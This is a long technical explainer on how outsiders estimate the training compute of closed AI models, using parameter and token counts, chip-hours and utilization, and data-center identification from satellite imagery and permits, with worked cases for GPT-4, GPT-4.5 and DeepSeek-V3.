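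A model that refuses to answer questions also looks smaller than it is. Without extended reasoning, Claude Opus 4.6 is estimated at about 1.3 trillion parameters and Opus 4.8 at 236 billion. Li attributes the lower estimate to Opus 4.8 refusing more often.

*Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) derives a model's minimum parameter count by checking whether it can supply the next word in fragments of famous texts, such as *Hamlet* and the US Constitution. The minimum was below the true total for all 16 open mixture-of-experts models tested, but it ranged from 11% to 86% of that total, so no fixed multiplier can turn it into an estimate. The method gave minimums of 433 billion parameters for Claude Opus 4.6 and 111 billion for GPT-4o.

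All three approaches apply to GPT-4o. Its score of 65.4% on Li's questions corresponds to about 390 billion parameters, with a range of 120 billion to 1.2 trillion. Erdil's range is 100 to 400 billion, and Nikolić's minimum is 111 billion. A total between about 120 and 400 billion is consistent with all three, and the agreement supports this range because speed and memory are different kinds of evidence.

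Both memory tests measure total parameters, so the estimator still has to guess what share is active. The share is about 1 in 6 in the leaked account of GPT-4, 1 in 18 in DeepSeek-V3 and 1 in 31 in Kimi K2, an open model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Applied to Li's central figure for GPT-5.5, these shares give 150 to 730 billion active parameters. An average across developers may not help. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*, Patel, the firm's founder, describes OpenAI's models as sparser than Anthropic's.

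### Finding the number of tokens

Leaks occasionally provide D. In May 2023 the American broadcaster CNBC reported, from internal Google documents, that the company's PaLM 2 model had 340 billion parameters and had trained on 3.6 trillion tokens. Google's paper on the model withheld its size, as Carlini and colleagues note. The leaked figures give:

6 × 3.4e11 × 3.6e12 = 7.3e24 FLOP

Google had disclosed that the largest PaLM 2 model was smaller than the original PaLM but used more training compute. PaLM had 540 billion parameters and was trained with about 2.5e24 FLOP, so the leak is consistent with both statements.

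Official disclosures can be too coarse to use. Under the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), developers place their text data in one of three size bands, the highest being "more than 10 trillion tokens". That band includes both GPT-5.5 and SmolLM3, an open model with 3 billion parameters. The band also gives the size of the dataset, whereas D includes repeats. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, from AIAL, a research group in Dublin, reports that many developers haven't complied and that the existing summaries are very hard to find.

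The developer's other models are usually a better guide. Meta trained the 8-, 70- and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens each, so the token count for any one of them would have been a good estimate for the others. The method works less well across generations. Meta used only 2 trillion tokens for Llama 2, and Alibaba doubled its count from 18 trillion for Qwen2.5 to 36 trillion for Qwen3.

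You can estimate an open model's training token count, D, from its training compute and active parameter count, even if the developer doesn't publish it. OpenAI reported that gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million H100-hours to train, which is 3.0e24 FLOP at 40% utilization. The model has 5.1 billion active parameters.

D ≈ 3.0e24 ÷ (6 × 5.1e9) ≈ 9.8e13

The result is 98 trillion tokens, or half that if utilization was 20%. Some of the chip time probably went to reinforcement learning, which lowers the figure further. Still, the estimate suggests that OpenAI was willing to train on several times as many tokens as Meta used for Llama 3.

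The amount of text in the world sets a loose upper limit on D, the number of training tokens. In 2024 Epoch AI's researchers estimated the usable stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a range of 100 to 1,000 trillion. Developers can train on the same text about four times with little loss of value, and they can add synthetic data. A D of several hundred trillion is therefore possible, and the limit rules out only absurdly high estimates.

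### Tokens per parameter

When nothing else is available, estimators often assume a ratio r of tokens to parameters and set D = r × N. The best-known value is 20, from the Chinchilla paper of 2022. DeepMind's researchers trained more than 400 models and looked for the N and D that gave the best predictions for a fixed amount of compute. They concluded that developers should increase both in equal proportion. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter.

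Before this, developers had followed Kaplan and colleagues' earlier results, which favored larger models and less data. The Chinchilla ratio was a fair guess for a model designed soon after the paper came out, but published and leaked figures show how poor a guess it is now:

| Model | Active parameters (billions) | Tokens (trillions) | Tokens per active parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 | 0.3 | 1.7 |
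| Chinchilla (2022) | 70 | 1.4 | 20 |
| PaLM 2 (2023, leaked) | 340 | 3.6 | 11 |
| GPT-4 (2023, leaked) | 280 | 13 | 46 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 405 | 15.6 | 39 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 37 | 14.8 | 400 |
| Qwen3-8B (2025) | 8 | 36 | 4,500 |

The increase happened mainly because Chinchilla's ratio minimizes only training compute. Serving a model takes about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token. Training a 100-billion-parameter model on 2 trillion tokens takes 1.2e24 FLOP, but serving 20 trillion tokens to its users takes 4e24 FLOP. The developer saves compute overall by training a smaller model on more tokens than Chinchilla's ratio prescribes, which researchers call overtraining.

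Erdil attributes the change to the surge in demand after ChatGPT and GPT-4. Reasoning models strengthened the incentive, because they may generate many hidden tokens for each token the user sees. Distillation also helped, since it can make a small model perform better than its size would suggest.

Sparse models have a different optimal ratio of training tokens to parameters than dense models, even when serving costs don't matter. Extra experts let a model store more without adding operations per token, and each expert processes only some of the text. In DeepSeek-V3, the average routed expert processed 1/32 of the tokens, or about 460 billion. Some analysts now assume about 40 tokens per parameter for a large dense model, 120 per active parameter when one in eight parameters is active, and 240 when one in thirty is. These ratios are meant to reach a given performance with the least training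 compute, so an overtrained model can still be far above them.

### How the ratio squares the error

Substituting D = r × N into the 6ND rule gives:

Training compute = 6 × N × (r × N) = 6 × r × N²

When D is estimated as a fixed multiple of N, overestimating N by a factor of two makes the compute estimate four times too high. If GPT-4o were dense, with 200 billion parameters and 20 training tokens per parameter, the estimate would be 4.8e24 FLOP. Erdil's factor-of-two uncertainty about the parameter count widens this to between 1.2e24 and 1.9e25 FLOP, or from about an eighth of the EU's threshold to nearly twice it. Confusing total with active parameters causes an even larger error. If only 31 billion were active, the estimate based on 200 billion would be about 40 times too high.

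An independent estimate of D avoids the squaring. Suppose N is uncertain by a factor of 2, and r by a factor of 3. In the formula for combining errors, the uncertainty in N now counts twice:

ln k = √( (2 × ln 2)² + (ln 3)² ), so k ≈ 5.9

If the factor of 3 applies instead to a value of D taken from the developer's other models, the combined uncertainty is a factor of 3.7. It makes sense to look for D first and assume a ratio only if that fails.

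An analyst who already has a compute estimate can work backwards to the number of active parameters, N = √(compute ÷ 6r), where r is the number of tokens per active parameter. Because of the square root, a fourfold error in compute causes only a twofold error in N. For example, 1.3e27 FLOP and 120 tokens per active parameter give 1.3 trillion active parameters, or about 11 trillion in total if one in eight is active. Somebody who later finds the 11 trillion figure without its derivation might put it into the 6ND rule with the same ratios, recover 1.3e27 and mistake this for confirmation of the compute estimate, when it only reverses the first calculation.

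### Which evidence to trust

The ranking below is for models whose developers have published neither N nor D. The error estimates for speed and knowledge tests come from the studies above, and the other error estimates are judgments.

| Evidence, most reliable first | What it provides | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
| Internal documents seen by an established news outlet | N and D | Small, if they describe the released model |
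| Detailed account by a named analyst with unnamed sources | N and D | Unknown, but details allow some checks |
| Developer's other models | D | Small within a generation, 2–8x across generations |
| Serving speed and price | A number between active and total N | 2x at best |
| Knowledge tests | Total N | About 3x, and too low if the model often refuses |
| Assumed tokens per parameter | D | 10x or more |
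| Anonymous posts | A number to investigate | No basis for an error range |

PaLM 2 belongs in the first row and GPT-4 in the second. The engineer George Hotz described GPT-4 as a mixture-of-experts model on the Latent Space podcast in 2023, and SemiAnalysis later published a much fuller account. OpenAI has never confirmed the details. GPT-4's score on Li's questions corresponds to about 625 billion parameters, a third of the leaked 1.8 trillion, but the 90% interval just includes the leaked figure. This supports the leak only weakly, though the leakers could not have influenced the evidence.

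The rumor that GPT-6 has 10 trillion parameters is very weak evidence of the model's size. Two Chinese news sites, 华尔街见闻 and 凤凰网, published it in August 2026, but they are not independent sources, because both ran the same article from a third outlet under the headline *OpenAI曝光GPT-6！传10万亿参数，8月强行发布*. The article is based mainly on posts from an X account called ChrisGPT. It also mentions several people who gave a similar figure in July, but doesn't name them.

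### Spotting a repeated leak

Most repeated estimates are not obvious copies, so the best test is to trace each one to its original source and check whether the later source adds anything. The Decoder's *Large language models aren't so large anymore, AI analysts estimate* gives 200 billion parameters for GPT-4o and 400 billion for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it credits Epoch AI for both, so it adds no evidence. Later repeats may drop both the credit and the warning that the figures could be off by a factor of two. By 2026, a forum commenter was stating the 400 billion figure as fact.

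People can also cite an estimate for one model as evidence about another. Alan D. Thompson, who maintains a table of model sizes, cites Epoch AI's estimate of 200 billion parameters as an outside check on his own figure for OpenAI's o1, but Erdil made that estimate for GPT-4o. The check therefore depends on the further assumption that the two models share a base, which may well be true.

Different methods can also agree because their inputs come from the same source. *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, an essay on GPT-4.5, calculates GPT-4's compute in two ways, from 280 billion active parameters and 13 trillion tokens, and from the leaked chip count and training time. Both give about 2e25 FLOP. But SemiAnalysis's account covered both the architecture and the training hardware, so one leak probably supplied both sets of inputs. If a leaker had derived the token count from the chip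 count and training time, or the reverse, the two results would match even if both were wrong.

The estimate for GPT-4o also depends on the GPT-4 leak, because Erdil obtained 200 billion parameters by scaling down from a model with 1.8 trillion. If GPT-4 was half that size, every estimate based on the leaked figure needs checking, including those that don't mention GPT-4.

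## Multiplying chips, time and utilization

An outsider who can't estimate N or D may still know which chips the developer used and for how long. Together with the chip's peak speed, these facts set a ceiling on training compute, and multiplying by utilization gives the estimate:

Training compute = chips × seconds × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilization

Developers often combine the first two inputs into chip-hours or chip-days. Epoch AI uses ImageGPT, an image model from OpenAI, as its worked example. OpenAI stated that the largest version took roughly 2,500 V100-days, the V100 being an Nvidia chip with a 16-bit peak of 1.25e14 FLOP/s. At 30% utilization, this gives:

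2,500 × 86,400 × 1.25e14 × 0.3 = 8.1e21 FLOP

Only the chip-days came from OpenAI. Epoch AI assumed the number format and the utilization.

The chip count should include only the chips used in the run. Meta's cluster for Llama 3.1 405B had 24,000 H100s, but *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* states that the run used at most 16,000 of them, so an estimate based on the whole cluster would be at least 50% too high. For closed models, the chip count usually comes from news reports, company statements or evidence about the data center.

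### Peak speed and number formats

A chip can represent numbers with more or fewer bits. FP32 uses 32 bits, FP16 and BF16 use 16, and FP8 uses 8. Fewer bits mean less precision but faster arithmetic. Nvidia's data sheet for the A100 lists 19.5 TFLOP/s (trillion FLOP per second) in FP32 and 312 in BF16, so using the wrong figure changes the estimate by a factor of 16.

The data sheet gives a second BF16 figure for the A100, 624 TFLOP/s "with sparsity". Nvidia explains that the chip can double its throughput by skipping zeros in a network's weights when they follow a regular pattern. Ordinary training doesn't produce that pattern, so the right figure is the lower, "dense" one. Mixture-of-experts models are also called sparse, but in an unrelated sense.

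| Chip | BF16, dense | BF16, sparse | FP8, dense |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 624 | not supported |
| H100 | 989 | 1,979 | 1,979 |
| B200 | 2,250 | 4,500 | 4,500 |

*Peak speeds in TFLOP/s. The dense BF16 column is the usual choice.*

The H100's sparse BF16 peak and dense FP8 peak are both 1,979 teraFLOP/s, so the figure is easy to misread. *STORM* (2026), a paper on a model for drug discovery, gives it as the chip's BF16 peak without mentioning sparsity. This doesn't affect the paper's result, because it only uses the figure to convert H100-hours into hours on a smaller chip, the L4, and its L4 figure is also sparse. But anyone who multiplied 1,979 by a normal utilization to estimate BF16 training compute would get twice the true value.

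When a developer doesn't state the format, Epoch AI assumes 16-bit arithmetic on any chip with fast circuits for it, and a slower format on other chips. It never assumes TF32, an intermediate format, because every chip in its data that supports TF32 is faster at 16 bits. The uncertainty can be large for older models. MedBERT's developers trained the medical language model for a week on one V100 without stating the format, and Epoch AI thinks this omission could change the compute estimate by a factor of four.

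Estimators can no longer safely assume that large language models are trained in 16-bit precision. DeepSeek trained V3 mostly in FP8, and *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes an Nvidia model pretrained from start to finish with a 4-bit recipe. Nvidia tried switching to the slower 8-bit format near the end of training and found no lasting gain on benchmarks.

### What utilization counts

The standard measure is model FLOP utilization (MFU), which Google researchers introduced in their 2022 paper on the PaLM model:

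MFU = (tokens per second × FLOP per token) ÷ (chips × peak FLOP/s per chip)

The numerator of model FLOPs utilization (MFU) includes only the operations that the model requires, so MFU is the right quantity for estimating training compute. However, developers apply the definition in different ways.

One way that published utilization figures differ is in how they count attention operations. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) uses the PaLM paper's attention formula, which has a factor of 12 and includes comparisons with later tokens. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) leaves attention out because it made up only about 2% of the operations. The choice matters more for DeepSeek-V3, whose utilization is 43.7% with later tokens included and 38.9% without them, according to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025).

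The peak speed in the denominator also varies. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (2026) divides by the peak for the format the developer used, while *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026) always divides by the BF16 peak. The same FP8 run therefore has twice the utilization under the second definition.

MFU excludes recomputation, while hardware FLOP utilization includes it. *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* (2022) reports 56.3% MFU and 57.0% hardware FLOP utilization for a trillion-parameter model that repeated only a few steps that take little compute. The gap is much wider with full recomputation. In *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026), engineers corrected a team's formula to include the repeated pass, and the team's reported MFU rose from 26% to 33%. The old figure is better for estimating training compute, because the new one would make the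 estimate 27% too high.

### Idle time and restarts

Developers usually measure MFU while training is running smoothly, so an estimate based on calendar time also has to account for interruptions. Meta reports an MFU of 41% for most of its work on 16,384 chips, and useful training filled a little over 90% of the elapsed time. Utilization over the whole period was therefore about 37%.

Good engineering can keep the lost time very small. According to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), the Chinese company ByteDance kept 9,600 chips training for 97% of a three-month period despite tens of thousands of failures. By contrast, *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024) describes a run, apparently of Meta's OPT-175B, that should have taken about 25 days at its measured utilization but took 57. Using the full 57 days with that utilization would overestimate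 the run's compute by a factor of 2.3.

Restarts waste time even after the chips are working again, because the software has to warm up. The developers of the Beam model reached 21% utilization in steady running, but averaged only 18% over all the training steps.

Published chip-hours may or may not include time lost to failures and restarts, so the right utilization figure depends on which hours were counted. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) excludes retries from its table of chip-hours, but the entry for one long-context stage covers all the time the cluster was reserved, including startup and recovery. *Apertus* (2025) reports that the 70-billion-parameter version of the Swiss model took 6.74e24 FLOP and about 6 million chip-hours, not counting failures and downtime. Its Grace Hopper chips have the same BF16 peak as the H100, and at that peak the reported figures imply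 32% utilization. The developers also estimate that repeating the run would realistically take 90 days on 4,096 chips with overheads, or 8.8 million chip-hours, which would put utilization at 21%.

### Measured values

Epoch AI's range of 30–50% rests on few figures. When it looked for a trend among leading models, it had utilization estimates for only 22 of them, which suggested a rise of about 10% a year. Recent papers give a wider spread:

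| Run | Chips | Utilization | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 8,192–16,384 H100s | 38–43% | BF16 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2,048 H800s | 39% | FP8 run, BF16 peak |
| Apertus 70B | 4,096 Grace Hopper | 32% | Calculated above, without downtime |
| ByteDance's 175B model | 12,288 | 55% | Reported for its MegaScale training system |
| Deep Ignorance | 128 H100s | 56% | BF16 |
| ZGCM-1 | H100s | 60% | FP8 run, BF16 peak |
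| EngGPT2 | A100s | 21% | Pretraining only |
| Beam | B300s | 18–21% | BF16 peak, with and without restart warm-up |

The figure for ByteDance comes from *The Ghost in the Datacenter*. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtering dangerous knowledge out of training data, trained small models on 128 chips, which spend less time exchanging results than a large cluster does. *ZGCM-1* (2026) describes its 60% utilization as "BF16-equivalent". Its chips each ran at 585 TFLOP/s in FP8, which is about 30% of their FP8 peak.

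*EngGPT2* (2026) reports utilization of 21% for pretraining and as little as 8% for a later stage. Its developer multiplied chip-hours by measured speed for each stage and added the results to get 5.7e22 FLOP. The developer cited this total as evidence that the model is far below the EU's legal threshold of 1e25 FLOP.

Large clusters lose time in several ways. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, puts the overhead of exchanging results at 10–15% on 64 chips. When developers divide a model's layers among groups of chips, some groups have to wait for others to finish. This can waste another 15–25%, according to the book. Scattering a 512-chip job across a cluster at random can make it two or three times slower.

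Software also affects utilization. Patel and Nishball (2025), in *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks*, compared versions of Nvidia's training software on the same 128 H100s. Utilization for a model the size of GPT-3 rose from 34% to 54% between January and December 2024. The benchmarks also reached 54% for Llama 3 405B on up to 2,304 chips, while Meta got 41% on 16,384. Benchmarks are a poor guide to a production run of several months because they run for a short time on a well-tuned cluster.

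For a large run by an experienced developer, 35–40% of the BF16 peak over calendar time is a sensible central guess, or slightly more if the chip-hours exclude downtime. Lower values are plausible for new chips or a less experienced team, and reinforcement learning needs a lower figure than pretraining. Guessing 39% when the true value is between 30% and 50% produces an error of at most 1.3x, and the full range of 18% to 56% lies within a factor of 1.8 of its geometric midpoint. A wrong chip count can easily cause a larger error.

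### GPT-4

The best-known estimate of this kind is for GPT-4. It uses these inputs:

25,000 chips × 90 to 100 days × 86,400 seconds × 3.12e14 FLOP/s × 0.34 = 2.1e25 to 2.3e25 FLOP

Epoch AI's figure of 2.1e25 also rests on hardware and training time.

Only the peak speed is well established. It comes from Nvidia's data sheet, and 16-bit arithmetic is the natural assumption because the A100 doesn't support FP8. OpenAI has not confirmed the other inputs. Patel and Wong (2023), in *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*, attributed their information to "many sources" without naming any. Summaries that circulated afterward gave about 25,000 A100s, 90 to 100 days, and utilization of 32–36%, and cited a very large number of failures and restarts as one reason for the low utilization.

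Later articles repeat these figures without adding evidence. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* attributes the chip count and duration to leaked data that SemiAnalysis analyzed. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) takes the same 90 to 100 days from Epoch AI's database, which relies on second-hand reporting for this model.

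Someone seems to have worked out the utilization figure backwards from GPT-4's total compute, which the same summaries put at 2.15e25 FLOP. Dividing that total by what 25,000 A100s could do at peak speed gives 32% for 100 days and 35.5% for 90 days, almost exactly the leaked range. If the utilization figure was calculated this way, the hardware estimate only reproduces the original 2.15e25 and can't be used to check it.

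A later article from the same firm, *100,000 H100 Clusters* (Patel and Nishball, 2024), kept the duration and the 2.15e25 FLOP but lowered the chip count to about 20,000, which implies a utilization of 40–44%. Combining the new chip count with the old 34% utilization would give 1.7e25 FLOP.

If the leak is genuine, the estimate is probably right to within a factor of 1.5, because the chip counts differ by only 25% and the plausible range for utilization is narrow. Epoch AI's documentation is much more cautious, citing GPT-4 as an example of a "speculative" estimate, which allows for a factor of about 31 either way. The upper end of that range seems too high, because it would put GPT-4 at 6.5e26 FLOP, above Grok 4. But Epoch is right to be cautious about the sources, since all the uncertain inputs trace back to one firm.

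### Checking the method on DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek published its chip time and enough data to calculate the operation count, so the formula can be solved for utilization. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* gives 2.788 million H800-hours for the full training. The H800 is a version of the H100 for the Chinese market, with slower links between chips but the same peak BF16 speed.

Ceiling: 2.788e6 × 3,600 × 9.89e14 = 9.9e24 FLOP

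Implied utilization: 3.3e24 ÷ 9.9e24 = 33%

DeepSeek's own utilization figure is 38.9%, which differs for two reasons. First, the 3.3e24 FLOP estimate leaves out attention. Zhao and colleagues count 250 billion FLOP per token in full, compared with 222 billion under the 6ND rule. Second, the 2.788 million GPU-hours include later stages of training, while pretraining alone took 2.664 million. Correcting for both gives 39.0%.

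DeepSeek's published chip-hours seem to include no downtime. Zhao and colleagues report that the cluster processed 272.8 billion tokens a day. At that rate, 14.8 trillion tokens take 54 days, or 2.67 million chip-hours, which is within 0.1% of the published figure. Either the cluster hardly ever stopped, or DeepSeek calculated the hours from its normal speed and the run may have taken longer than 54 days.

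But DeepSeek trained in FP8, and the 33% utilization becomes about 17% when measured against the FP8 peak. An outsider who knew the chip-hours and the format, and assumed a typical 40% utilization of the FP8 peak, would get 7.9e24 FLOP, 2.4 times the 6ND figure. Assuming 40% of the BF16 peak instead gives 4.0e24 FLOP, which matches the corrected count from earlier.

FP8 doubles a chip's peak speed but not its actual training speed. Some steps stay in 16 bits, and Zhao and colleagues describe how rescaling 8-bit results adds work by moving data back and forth within the chip. In the 2025 benchmarks by Patel and Nishball, Llama 3 405B reached 43% of the FP8 peak and 54% of the BF16 peak, so training was 1.6 times as fast in FP8. It was 1.5 times as fast for the GPT-3-sized model, and ZGCM-1's developers also estimate a ratio of about 1.5.

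The peak and the utilization therefore have to refer to the same format. For an H100 run in an unknown format, it makes sense to calculate the throughput twice, once with 40% of the BF16 peak and once with 30% of the FP8 peak. This gives 396 and 594 TFLOP/s per chip, a factor of 1.5 apart. Combining one format's peak with the other's utilization can make the estimate wrong by a factor of two or more.

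### How mistakes show up

If an independent operation count is available, dividing it by the maximum number of operations the chips could have performed during training gives an implied utilization. Most mistakes push this figure outside the normal range.

| Implied utilization | Likely cause | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Above 100% | Total parameters in the 6ND rule, or an FP32 peak for a 16-bit run | DeepSeek-V3 with all 671 billion parameters: 600% |
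| 60–100% | An FP8 run measured against the BF16 peak, or too few chips or days | Llama 3 405B in the FP8 benchmark: 86% |
| 15–25% | A sparse or FP8 peak in place of the dense BF16 one, or a lot of downtime | Llama 3.1 405B against 1,979 TFLOP/s: 20% |
| Wrong by 24x or 3,600x | Days, hours and seconds mixed up | Entering chip-hours as chip-seconds |

A value in the 15–25% row may also be genuine, as it was for EngGPT2 and Beam. Counting recomputed operations is harder to spot because it raises the estimate by at most a third, so the result still looks normal.

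Without an operation count, the best check is the speed per chip. *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* (2025) assigns the H100 a peak of 2,000 TFLOP/s in FP8 and a utilization of 55.2%, so each chip would train at 1,104 TFLOP/s. That is faster than the chip's BF16 peak and nearly twice the 585 TFLOP/s that ZGCM-1 reached in FP8. The paper concludes that about 350 H100s could train its model in 150 days, but at ZGCM-1's speed it would take about 660.

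## Identifying the training cluster from public evidence

To use the chip-time formula on a closed model, outsiders have to work out which data center trained it, how many chips it held at the time, and when the run started and ended. The size of a site is usually the easiest thing to establish, because a building that uses as much power as a city is hard to hide. It is harder to learn who used the chips and how many were used to train one model.

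### Finding a site and measuring its power

A data center turns nearly all its electricity into heat, and most of the equipment that removes the heat stands outdoors. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which documents its database of large AI data centers, lists three features that together distinguish these sites from warehouses in satellite images: cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators beside the building, and an electrical substation. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, most of these features are visible when each pixel covers 50 centimeters, but the small fans on some cooling units are visible only when each pixel covers less than 30 centimeters. Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites are much coarser, but they are taken often and show when builders cleared the land and put on the roofs.

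The cooling fans make it possible to estimate a site's power. Epoch AI used the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to build a model that predicts a unit's capacity from its type, its size, and the number and diameter of its fans. Multiplying that capacity by the number of units gives the heat the site can remove, which is close to the power it can use. One Google building in Omaha has seven cooling towers with two 5.5-meter fans each, for which the model predicts 210.5 MW. A permit for the building gives the flow of cooling water, which converts to about 212 MW.

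Other estimates are less exact. The model's predictions fell between 77% and 118% of the reference values Epoch AI had, and Epoch AI expects 80% of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4. However, it tuned the model on those reference values, so errors at new sites may be larger. Mistaking one type of cooling for another causes larger errors. Epoch AI once took the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data centers have no obvious outdoor fans, yet one can hold tens of thousands of chips.

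Permits provide a separate check. A US data center normally needs an air quality permit for its backup diesel generators, and the application gives their number and capacity. Operators often install enough backup for the whole site, but at the largest sites they increasingly install less, which makes an estimate based on generator capacity too low. Applications for gas turbines often include blueprints and the number of planned buildings. Grid operators also announce large new customers, and tax agreements and company reports sometimes give further details. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI had six power estimates, ranging from 139 to 190 MW per building, and settled on 147 MW.

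Permits and announcements describe plans, which may be years from completion. A Stargate site in Shackelford County, Texas, should eventually reach 2 GW, but Epoch AI put its 2026 capacity at zero. The Federation of American Scientists compared company announcements with satellite images of xAI's Colossus in Memphis and a site in the United Arab Emirates, and found inconsistencies. Its report also discusses a 2024 argument by the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz that satellite images reveal little about the number of chips, their type or their power use. They are right that the images don't show the chips, but the cooling equipment gives a fair estimate of power. Estimating the number of chips from that power takes several more assumptions.

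### From megawatts to chips

An H100 has a rated power of 700 watts. The server around it also contains processors, memory and fans, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives a total of 1,275 watts per chip, or 1.82 times the rating. Cooling and power losses add a facility overhead. With an overhead of 1.08, a 150 MW site could hold:

150,000,000 ÷ (700 × 1.82 × 1.08) ≈ 109,000 chips

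This is a high estimate. An overhead of 1.08 is close to the yearly average at Google, which runs unusually efficient data centers, but a site needs more cooling on its hottest days. Epoch AI therefore assumes 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for other operators. It also adds 14% for computing equipment outside the servers, such as network switches. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) used a factor of 2.03 for all equipment other than the chips and 1.12 for the facility in 2024.

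| Assumptions | Watts per H100 | H100s in 150 MW |
|---|---|---|
| Worked example: 1.82 × 1.08 | 1,376 | 109,000 |
| 150 MW covers computing equipment only: 1.82 × 1.14 | 1,454 | 103,000 |
| Pilz and colleagues: 2.03 × 1.12 | 1,592 | 94,000 |
| Epoch AI, large cloud company: 1.82 × 1.14 × 1.2 | 1,744 | 86,000 |
| Epoch AI, other operator: 1.82 × 1.14 × 1.4 | 2,035 | 74,000 |

The highest and lowest results differ by a factor of 1.5, although all start from the same 150 MW. Much of the difference comes from whether that figure covers the whole facility or only the computing equipment (IT power). Press reports often don't specify which, and Pilz and colleagues note that owners' figures aren't standardized either. A reported figure could also be average consumption, which Epoch AI puts at 60–80% of capacity. Mistaking it for capacity gives a chip count that is 20–40% too low.

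Colossus 1 is a useful test of estimating chip counts from power because its chips are fairly well known. Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025), in *xAI's Colossus 2*, estimate that it has roughly 200,000 H100s and H200s and 30,000 GB200s, with about 300 MW of power. By Epoch AI's figures, those chips would need 353 MW of IT power. An estimate based on 300 MW would therefore miss about 15% of the chips, or nearly 40% if the 300 MW covers the whole facility and the facility uses 1.4 times its IT power.

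The type of chip matters more than most of these overheads. With 150 MW of IT power, a site could run 103,000 H100s or about 72,000 GB200s. Each GB200 has 2.53 times the peak speed of an H100, so the GB200 site would have the capacity of 182,000 H100s. Analysts call this unit the H100-equivalent. Because it measures speed, it has to be paired with the H100's peak in the chip-time formula, whatever chips the site uses. Nvidia also uses the name GB200 for a module containing two of these chips, so a count of modules is half the count of chips.

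If nobody has reported the chip type, Epoch AI infers it from the chips the owner was buying about three months before the data center opened. For a Microsoft data center that opened in the second quarter of 2025, it would assume Nvidia's B200. This delay is uncertain. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that the cloud company CoreWeave needed about three months to install hardware in early 2025 but only weeks by the end of that year. The assumed delay also affects estimates of how much computing power is running worldwide. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which 16 million were running if installation took one quarter and 12 million if it took two.

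### Who used the chips

A data center's owner is often not its user. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips, and Epoch AI says the arrangements for any given site are often secret. At some sites, the user is easier to identify. For example, many press reports describe Amazon's large campus in Indiana as built for Anthropic, so it is reasonable to assume that Anthropic uses most or all of it.

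The company using a site can also change. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 from xAI, so the site is evidence about xAI's models before that deal and about Anthropic's afterward. The training site may not appear in any public database. As of December 2026, Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a range of 30% to 79%.

### Dating the run

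A training run cannot start before its chips are working, and it must end before the model's release, usually early enough to leave time for post-training and safety tests. It must also end after the knowledge cutoff, the date of the latest events the model learned about in training. The cutoff is weak evidence of when the run started, because a developer may stop collecting text months before training begins.

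These limits often leave a window of a year or more, so estimators narrow it using typical training durations. Epoch AI found that training times for the largest language models have grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. It also calculated that a developer planning a run longer than about nine months would do better to wait and start with newer chips and methods, though estimates of that limit range from 6 to 14 months.

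A data center's opening date is a poor guide to when the final training run started. The developer may first use the chips to serve customers or run experiments, and may add more chips during training.

### GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 on February 27, 2025, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025). Its knowledge cutoff was October 2023, as *OpenAI’s GPT-4.5 Goes Big* reported, which leaves a window of 16 months. Epoch AI thinks that the run probably began in May 2024 and ended in September, and gives these ranges, from the 10th to the 90th percentile:

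| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| H100s | 40,000 | 100,000 |
| Days | 90 | 165 |

May through September is 153 days, so the upper end of the range allows for slightly more than all five months. If training times grew by a factor of 1.4 a year from GPT-4's 90 to 100 days, a model released in early 2025 would have trained for about 180 days. This suggests that the upper half of the range is at least as plausible as the lower half.

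Multiplying the low estimates of chip count and training time gives 3.6 million chip-days, and multiplying the high estimates gives 16.5 million. The two inputs are unlikely to be both at their low ends or both at their high ends, and the formula for combining independent errors gives a narrower range of 4.5 to 13 million chip-days. At normal utilization, that is a few times 1e26 FLOP.

Epoch AI based the chip count on satellite images of Microsoft's data center in Goodyear, Arizona, and on a third-party estimate. Its newer page on the site, *Microsoft Goodyear*, fits the range poorly. According to that page, only one building was operating in mid-2024, with room for about 29,000 H100s. The second opened in January 2025, after the run had supposedly ended, and brought total capacity to 58,000.

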